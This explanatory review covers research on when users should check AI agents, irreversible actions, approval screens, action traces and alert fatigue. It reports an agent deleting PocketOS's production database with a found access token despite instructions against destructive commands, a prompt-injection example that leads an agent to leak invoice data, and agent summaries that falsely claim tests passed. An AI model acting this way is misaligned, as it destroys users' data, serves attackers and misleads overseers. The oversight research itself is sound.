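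Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing a cooking game. When an agent finished, people usually checked whether the result was what they wanted (confirmation). If it wasn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

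### A formula for the quickest schedule

The model treats a task as a series of *N* steps. Each step has some probability of succeeding if the work before it is right, and once a step goes wrong, all later work counts as wrong too. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. In slightly condensed notation, the expected time to finish the task correctly, on top of the agent's first run, is

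*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*<sub>j</sub> + *P*<sub>ij</sub> *V*(*j*) + Σ<sub>m</sub> *Q*<sub>im</sub> [*D*<sub>im</sub> + *K*<sub>m</sub> + *R*<sub>mj</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* that could be the first to go wrong. The other symbols are:

- *C*<sub>j</sub>: the time the user takes to confirm the result after step *j*.
- *P*<sub>ij</sub>: the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* all succeed, which is the product of their individual probabilities.
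- *Q*<sub>im</sub>: the probability that the steps before *m* succeed and step *m* fails.
- *D*<sub>im</sub>: the time the user takes to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* one by one until the error turns up.
- *K*<sub>m</sub>: the time the user takes to tell the agent how to correct step *m*.
- *R*<sub>mj</sub>: the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*n*): the expected time still needed once the user has confirmed step *n*, if all later checks come at the best points. It is the smallest value of *T*(*n*, *j*) for any next check *j*, and *V*(*N*) is zero.

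If the work is right at step *j*, the user spends time only on the check and the agent continues. If it is wrong, the user also spends time diagnosing the error, correcting it and redoing the work, and the process restarts from the last correct step.

A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, which always has a check after it. It first works out where a user who has confirmed everything except the last step should check next, then does the same for a user who has confirmed everything except the last two, and so on back to the start. It places checks closer together where errors are more likely, and further apart when each check takes longer or when finding mistakes and redoing the work is quick.

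### An eight-step example

Suppose a task has eight steps. A check takes one minute, inspecting a step during diagnosis takes half a minute, and redoing a step takes two minutes. The example leaves out correction time because the user has to correct each error once under any schedule.

If the user checks every step and 10% of steps go wrong, the expected time per step is (1 + 0.1 × 2.5) / 0.9, or about 1.39 minutes. Inspecting and redoing a failed step takes 2.5 minutes, and dividing by 0.9 accounts for new attempts that also fail. The expected time for eight steps is 11.1 minutes. The table gives the expected minutes of checking and repair for five fixed schedules.

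| Checks after | 10% of steps go wrong | 1% of steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| Steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Steps 3, 6 and 8 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Steps 4 and 8 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Step 8 only | 11.5 | 2.0 |

At a 10% error rate, both extremes are slow, and the three schedules in between are within about 20 seconds of each other. At 1%, a single check at the end is best. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues gave similar results. In a 16-step task, the model's schedule had a single final check once each step was 99% reliable. Placing the best number of checks at random points took only slightly longer than following the model's schedule.

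If the agent can redo everything, the exact position of the checks matters little. As agents become more reliable, saving time becomes a weaker reason to stop them midway.

### The 48-person experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university, using a simulated agent with fixed speeds and errors. Participants supervised an eight-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step cooking game. They did each kind of task twice with different content, once with only a final check and once with the model's checks as well. The agent made its error at the same point both times.

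The model's checks reduced average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. When the error came early in a task, the checks cut completion time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the model's checks.

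The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the agent made an error in every task the researchers compared. Based on their estimates of its accuracy, it would finish about a third of tasks without an error, and on those tasks extra checks only add time. But real runs can also contain several errors, which would favour more checks.

Participants had nothing else to do while they waited. The agent's work took 78% of the total time, and the model counts all of it as the user's time. Someone who answers email while the agent runs might reasonably prefer a slower task with one interruption. The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with checking every step.

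The model assumes that users find every error. In the study of eight people, participants failed to find the error in five of 40 trials. In two hotel bookings it was unclear what counted as a mistake, and in three cooking games participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first wrong step. The model also treats all steps before a successful check as correct, so a user who missed an error at a check and followed the model would later search only the steps after that check and never find the cause.

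Some evidence suggests that agents' errors tend to come early, when a check saves the most work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace 95 failed runs back to the fault that caused them. Half of the faults arose within the first 18% of the run. The model was instructed to record the earliest fault that led to the failure, which may exaggerate the pattern. Still, the finding supports checking the agent's plan or first results before letting it continue.

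### When an agent can't redo the work

Zhou and colleagues measure how much time a mistake wastes, and leave financial loss, privacy breaches and permanent deletion to future work. A late check on reversible work wastes only time, but the check has to come before an action that leaks data or destroys the only copy of something. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records the user's consent too late.

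Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The person or program undoing the action must already have permission to restore it. Outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it. A leaked password fails the third condition, however good the backups are.

Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action compensatable if a second action can make up for it, as when someone sends a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The recipients have still read the first message, so an "undo" button for such an action should make clear what it can't reverse.

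An irreversible step makes a big difference in the eight-step example. Suppose step 6 emails a report to customers, and a wrong report would take the company ten hours to repair. At a 1% error rate, the quickest schedule has one check, after step 8. Under that schedule, the chance that at least one of the first five steps was wrong when the report went out is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%, which adds about 29 minutes of expected repair work. Adding a check after step 5 takes 0.6 minutes more on average. If the user finds every error, that check is worthwhile when a mistake would take more than about 13 minutes to repair.

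At a 10% error rate, the quickest schedule already includes a check after step 6, just after the email is sent. Moving that check to after step 5 doesn't change the expected time, and it lets the user see the report before the customers do. The user should also see the recipient list, because step 6 can go wrong too.

More generally, an extra check before an irreversible action is worthwhile if

*e* × *H* × (1 − *M*) > *c*,

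where *e* is the chance that the work is wrong, *H* is the cost of the resulting harm, *M* is the reviewer's miss rate and *c* is the extra time the check takes. Suppose the user misses 86.4% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands in Claude Code. The check still saves four minutes on average for 0.6 minutes of extra work, but about 25 of the 29 minutes of expected loss remain. Making the mistake reversible would help much more, for example by holding the email for an hour so that someone can withdraw it.

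### How many actions are irreversible?

Checking every irreversible action is practical only if there are few of them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. It judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user asked to approve only irreversible actions would get eight requests per 1,000 actions. Auto mode in Claude Code also focuses on irreversible actions.

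Waghmare and Sufi got a much higher figure, 22%. They used recorded runs of benchmark tasks to test a rule that requires approval before any action not known to be exactly reversible. In ordinary runs, the rule would have stopped the agents at 1,904 of 8,761 actions. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have stopped them 1,895 times, so judging reversibility did not reduce the number of requests.

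The two figures measure different things. Waghmare and Sufi's rule also stops partly reversible or unrecognised actions, and it counts some web visits as possible leaks. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo. Anthropic's classifier also rated each action from limited context, so it could have labelled deleting the only copy of something as routine tidying.

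People also find reversibility hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings, on a five-level scale, for 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi later rated 148 of them with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 tools as less reversible than the draft had. Many of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the result.

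### Sandboxes, staged releases, backups and undo

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work without touching real systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents, and several used similar containment. One team's agent could read the live system but not change it, so it wrote bug reports for engineers. Other teams ran rule-based checks on an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them. The containment fails if the agent can find a password or key that works outside the sandbox.

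With a staged release, a company first holds a change for approval or gives it to a small group of users. If something breaks, engineers can withdraw the change before it reaches everyone. But staging offers little protection against a leak, because even one recipient may be enough to cause harm.

Backups and undo functions can fail in less obvious ways. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had someone else add legitimate work to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also erased a row that someone had added since.

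An agent that returns to an earlier state may also repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent's state also doesn't undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always cut back an agent's context, the text it works from, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world.

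Researchers have done little work on how to undo agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of them. Few of those could undo an external effect such as a payment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write that researchers often test recovery only in environments they can reset, which provides little evidence of how it would work in live services.

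### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

Several of these protections failed at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

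The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also gave full access to the live system. The agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume from its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent had sent its command through an API that deleted the volume immediately.

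Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS restored its next most recent copy, which was three months old, and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while rental customers arrived to collect cars. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still describes significant data loss, which matches Crane's first account but not the final outcome.

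A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer could easily have assumed the volume was part of the test system. The agent later wrote that it had made the same assumption, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. A token with narrower access would have been a more reliable safeguard. Abdelwahab says Railway offered such tokens but didn't make the choice clear, while Crane says every token had full access.

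Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, and now also delays the deletion of backups. Customers now have two days to notice that something is missing, rather than having to catch the command before it runs. That is easy with a database that a business uses every day, but much harder with an archive that nobody opens for months.

### Where developers put their checks

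Developers seem to choose checkpoints mostly by how they divide the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents. Much of their oversight came before the agent started, when they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They then split the job into small pieces that they could test separately, and reviewed each piece when the agent finished it.

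The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the pieces of work were small and quick to finish. When developers did notice a problem midway, correcting the agent often failed to get it back on track. One developer said the only thing that worked was to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Repairs can therefore take longer than Zhou and colleagues' model assumes. In the model, the agent keeps the steps before the first error and repeats only the rest, but these developers sometimes had to restart the whole piece. Even after a small fix, they felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Both problems are reasons to prefer small pieces, which leave less to restart and reread.

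The developers also varied their checks according to how serious a mistake would be. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But when they worked with unfamiliar tools, some trusted the agent and checked its work less because they couldn't judge it.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which the researchers also list as their employer. The interviews show how some skilled developers arrange their checks, but not how many errors those checks catch. Most of the tasks were fairly small.

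In Anthropic's usage data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, which may be partly right, but only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

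### The ten-step figure

Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. From late July to late October 2025, they surveyed people who build agents. Of 306 responses, they kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Only 60 of these answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. The cutoff is "at most 10" steps in the abstract but fewer than ten in the main text. In 47% of systems, a person intervened before the fifth step.

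Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through AI events and professional networks and did not audit the systems. They warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. A "step" could also mean anything from looking up a document to changing a customer's account.

The survey shows that many teams let their agents take only a few steps before a check in 2025. It doesn't show that ten steps is a good limit, because nobody measured whether stopping sooner caught more errors. In the interviews, teams said they set limits because the problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable and they needed speed. The share of teams with such short limits has probably fallen since, now that companies such as Nuro let agents work overnight.

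## Approval screens and action records: how the arrangement of evidence changes decisions

Even a well-timed check can fail if the screen leaves out what makes the action wrong. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

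In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

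### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, of which six were unsafe and six legitimate. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. The screens were:

- **Short prompt:** a brief description of the proposed action.
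- **Detailed prompt:** the description plus the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Log:** all of that, plus the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- **Linked screen:** the same facts as the log, rearranged. The user's restriction appears first, word for word. Below it, the history of the file sits beside the pending action, with the relevant steps highlighted.

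On the linked screen, a statement just above the buttons connects the history with the request. In the invoice case it begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The statement doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Linked screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
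| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People who saw more evidence rejected more legitimate requests as well as more unsafe ones, so part of the fall in unsafe approvals reflects a greater readiness to reject. But they were also better at telling the two apart, with sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.8 for the linked screen and 1.3 for the short prompt. If people using the short prompt had rejected legitimate requests as often as those using the linked screen did, they would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. By this rough estimate, readiness to reject accounts for 12 of the 31 percentage points separating the two screens' unsafe approval rates, and better judgment accounts for the other 19.

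### More information or better arrangement?

Most of the improvement came from showing people more material. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the short prompt and the log, and by 8.3 points between the log and the linked screen. The first drop is large enough that it is probably not due to chance, even with only 20 people per screen.

It is less clear which information helped, because the log added the user's restriction and the agent's history at the same time. The volunteers also hadn't written the restriction themselves, and the first two screens didn't show it. A real user who had typed "summary totals only" ten minutes earlier might need less reminding.

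Only the comparison between the log and the linked screen isolates the effect of arrangement, because those two contain the same facts. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked screen. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the linked screen could be much better than the log or slightly worse. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 460 unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times as many as the study had.

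The effect on legitimate requests is just as uncertain. The approval rate for these requests was 1.7 percentage points lower with the linked screen, with an interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher. The evidence that the linked screen saves about five seconds per decision is somewhat stronger, though that interval almost reaches zero.

The linked screen was meant for violations that depend on several connected steps, but it did no better on them. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. Thirty requests are too few to show that the linked screen doesn't help in these cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data has passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

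Adding a second reviewer doesn't supply evidence that the screen leaves out. In the invoice case, neither reviewer could see where the contents of the file came from, and neither could a third or fourth. If two people each saw the short prompt, either could reject the request, and their misses were independent, they would let through about 30% of unsafe requests (0.55 × 0.55) and spend about 33 seconds in total, both slightly less than for one person with the log. But because they lack the same evidence, they would tend to miss the same requests and so let through more than 30%.

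Reading the evidence takes time, however it is arranged. At the study's median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short prompt and 55 with the linked screen. Users who already find prompts tiresome probably won't accept the extra time for every command, so a linked screen makes most sense for a few consequential actions.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers would see. If unsafe requests were rare, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them, as in the baggage searches, though the screens might still rank in the same order.

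### When the screen itself is wrong

The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in real use reviewers depend on software to work out correctly where a file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records what the agent does, not what it reports. It treats each new file as containing material from everything the agent used to make it. This can overstate what a file contains, but it makes the monitor less likely to lose track of sensitive data.

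In a test with 120 unsafe actions, the monitor identified 107, missed seven, and marked six as unknown because it lacked evidence. It raised five false alarms on 120 acceptable actions. It found 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. The number of cumulative violations it found fell to 51 when it could observe only part of the agent's activity.

These failures would reduce the benefit of the linked screen. If the monitor provides the right statement for 89.2% of unsafe requests, and reviewers do as badly on the rest as people with the short prompt did, they would approve about 27.5% of all unsafe requests, not 24.2%. The figure could be higher if reviewers come to rely on the statement and stop looking at the steps behind it. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this by deliberately showing people wrong statements.

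The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models as agents on tasks that contained attacks. Blocking everything the monitor marked as a violation or unknown reduced the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Unauthorised effects still occurred in about 5% to 6% of runs, a much lower share than people let through with any of the screens, although the test cases were different.

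This is a fairly strong argument for letting software block the clear violations. Hossain and colleagues suggest that people could instead decide the unknown cases, with the screen showing what evidence is missing. In their test, people would have had to decide eight of 240 actions.

### Records of a web agent's work

An approval screen concerns one action, but users often come back to a finished task and have to decide whether the result is right. They usually get a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and records its actions as text and screenshots.

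In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

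The trace was long, and participants found it repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. In the failed pizza order, it wrongly recorded three items in the basket when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the trace. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification.

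People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart could plausibly encourage this mistake, because it can show a sensible sequence of steps while hiding the one that the agent carried out badly. The numbers are weak evidence for this explanation, because each display came with different tasks and the flowchart's may have been harder. The specification also took the longest to use, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others.

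The third study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary trace with a new interface that placed the specification beside it. Selecting a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each of the 12 new participants judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each version.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that this gain came from accepting more right answers, not from finding more errors. Participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version, but they rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

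When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Each of these averages covers only 11 to 13 judgments. The interval for the time difference includes zero, and the interval for the confidence difference only just excludes it.

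The new interface put green check marks beside requirements the agent had recorded as met, including some it hadn't met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this deliberately, since a real system would often have only the agent's account to rely on. They suspect the check marks contributed to the false confidence.

### Faster checks and greater confidence

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found much the same pattern in a similar experiment. It tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters applied. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, four with the tool and four with a conventional display of the answer, its source links and the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

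On tasks they got right, participants took an average of 130 seconds with the tool, down from 168 without it. Their average confidence across all tasks rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of seven. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the correct one in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tool saves time but may make reviewers more likely to miss relevant pages. Participants using the conventional display often repeated the agent's search in a browser, some of them before looking at its answer. With the tool, nearly all participants began with the pages it had selected, and in half of the tasks they got right, they never left the tool. That is efficient if the selection is complete, but the tool found only 86% of the relevant pages in an earlier test. Someone who repeats the search has a chance of finding a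 page that the agent or the tool missed.

A better display can make people much faster and more accurate when they know what to look for. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about coding agents' traces. With a diagram of how the steps were connected, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with an ordinary log. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. A reviewer deciding whether to accept finished work isn't given such questions and may not suspect that there is an error.

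### Defects that passed the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

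Participants readily spotted the visible failures and couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the final code 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most people hadn't simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
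|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The most common failure was to check the work but not test anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, people only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five, they produced a result that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

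One task shows why general tests weren't enough. The program had to add up each gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored both cancelled charges and refunds. The amounts below are invented.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
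| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Someone could run the first two tests a hundred times with different amounts and never find the defect. The third test reveals it immediately, but only to a person who thinks of refunds and knows what the total should be. Reading the code with the requirements in mind would also reveal it.

This was the easiest of the six defects, and participants fixed it in nine of 12 tasks. They fixed the hardest in only one of 12. In that task, the program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes. A test would reveal this only if one class ended exactly when the next began. Average confidence was 4.5 for the billing task and 4.1 for the class schedule, a small difference given how much worse participants did on the second. The 39% also depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

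### Confidence, activity and detection

These results suggest that neither a reviewer's confidence nor the amount of checking is a good substitute for measuring what the reviewer catches. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second half, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence barely changed and they still did extra checking on about 91% of tasks. The main improvement was that more participants recognised the defect, and more of their tests were probably relevant too.

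Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time on the successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But finding a defect creates extra work, which accounts for part of the additional time. An employer who set a minimum review time might therefore not get better reviews.

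People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better sign of success than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed only one of the two silent defects, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and someone who has just found a bug will naturally feel thorough. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable sign of success.

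Programming skill probably helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

A larger experiment also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what a piece of code should do. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit.

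A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect. This resembles the baggage searches in which a burst of common targets helped people find rare ones. The evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure and the defects differed in difficulty. Across all tasks, people fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

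### Long records and short summaries

Most of a full trace is irrelevant to the decision. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 web tasks, which took the agent about 12 steps on average, and judged that only about three of those steps were needed to verify the answer. The rest were dead ends, failed clicks and page loading. In the survey *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

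The usual alternative to the action record is the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

Unsupported claims in a summary are a more serious problem than omitted actions, since a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the trace. One summary stated "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the trace contained no push. Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. A reviewer who approved the plan and then reads only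 the summary may therefore miss the change.

Most of the new designs address this by putting a short account on top and linking it to the full record. The table gives the results of the three experiments in which people judged whether an agent's action or answer was acceptable.

| Addition to the ordinary record | People | Errors missed without it | Errors missed with it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
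| Statement linking the request to earlier steps | 40 | 39 of 120 | 29 of 120 | 39 s → 33 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 12 | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 233 s → 221 s |
| Reopened evidence pages | 14 | 11 of 28 | 9 of 28 | 168 s → 130 s |

The times in the first row are medians. In the last row, the times cover only tasks that participants got right, and the misses include any errors that they noticed but corrected wrongly.

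None of these experiments establishes that better arrangement helps people catch more errors, and all are too small to rule out a useful benefit. The linked statement has the most promising result. This may be because it is the only design that states the connection that makes an action wrong, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. There is a good case for using the reopened pages to save time. The list of requirements has the weakest case so far, especially if its check marks are based on the agent's own assessment of what it has done.

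Listing the agent's assumptions may still be worthwhile. Participants praised the list, and a few used it to find errors. It would have helped with the aquarium passes, where the answer depended on an estimated price and on whether the family lived in Washington state. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test the list separately from the rest of the interface.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking any claimed result that no action in the trace verifies. A warning that no test had run would be short and would point the reviewer to a specific gap. Nobody has yet tested whether such warnings change decisions, and automating them reliably may be difficult. A language model and a human checked the same 99 claims against the recorded actions. The human found no support for 63 claims, but the model accepted 37 of those.

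## Choosing what reaches a person: drug alerts and a model of a tiring reviewer

Reviewers can study the evidence for a decision only if they don't have too many decisions to make. Graded escalation is meant to limit that number by sending people only the riskiest items and letting the rest go ahead. Hospitals have long used a version of it in prescribing software, which checks each new prescription against the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor about dangerous combinations. The doctor can accept the warning, usually by cancelling one of the drugs, or override it and prescribe both. Overriding an alert is like approving an agent's command, because in both cases the action goes ahead.

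### Repeated alerts and total workload

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. They tested two explanations. Clinicians might get too much information to pick out what matters, or they might gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of New York clinics from January 2010 to June 2013. In that period, the software showed them about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

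Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower each time the share of repeats rose by five percentage points, where a repeat is a reminder the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Both figures are relative, so a 30% fall would take an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. They apply only to reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

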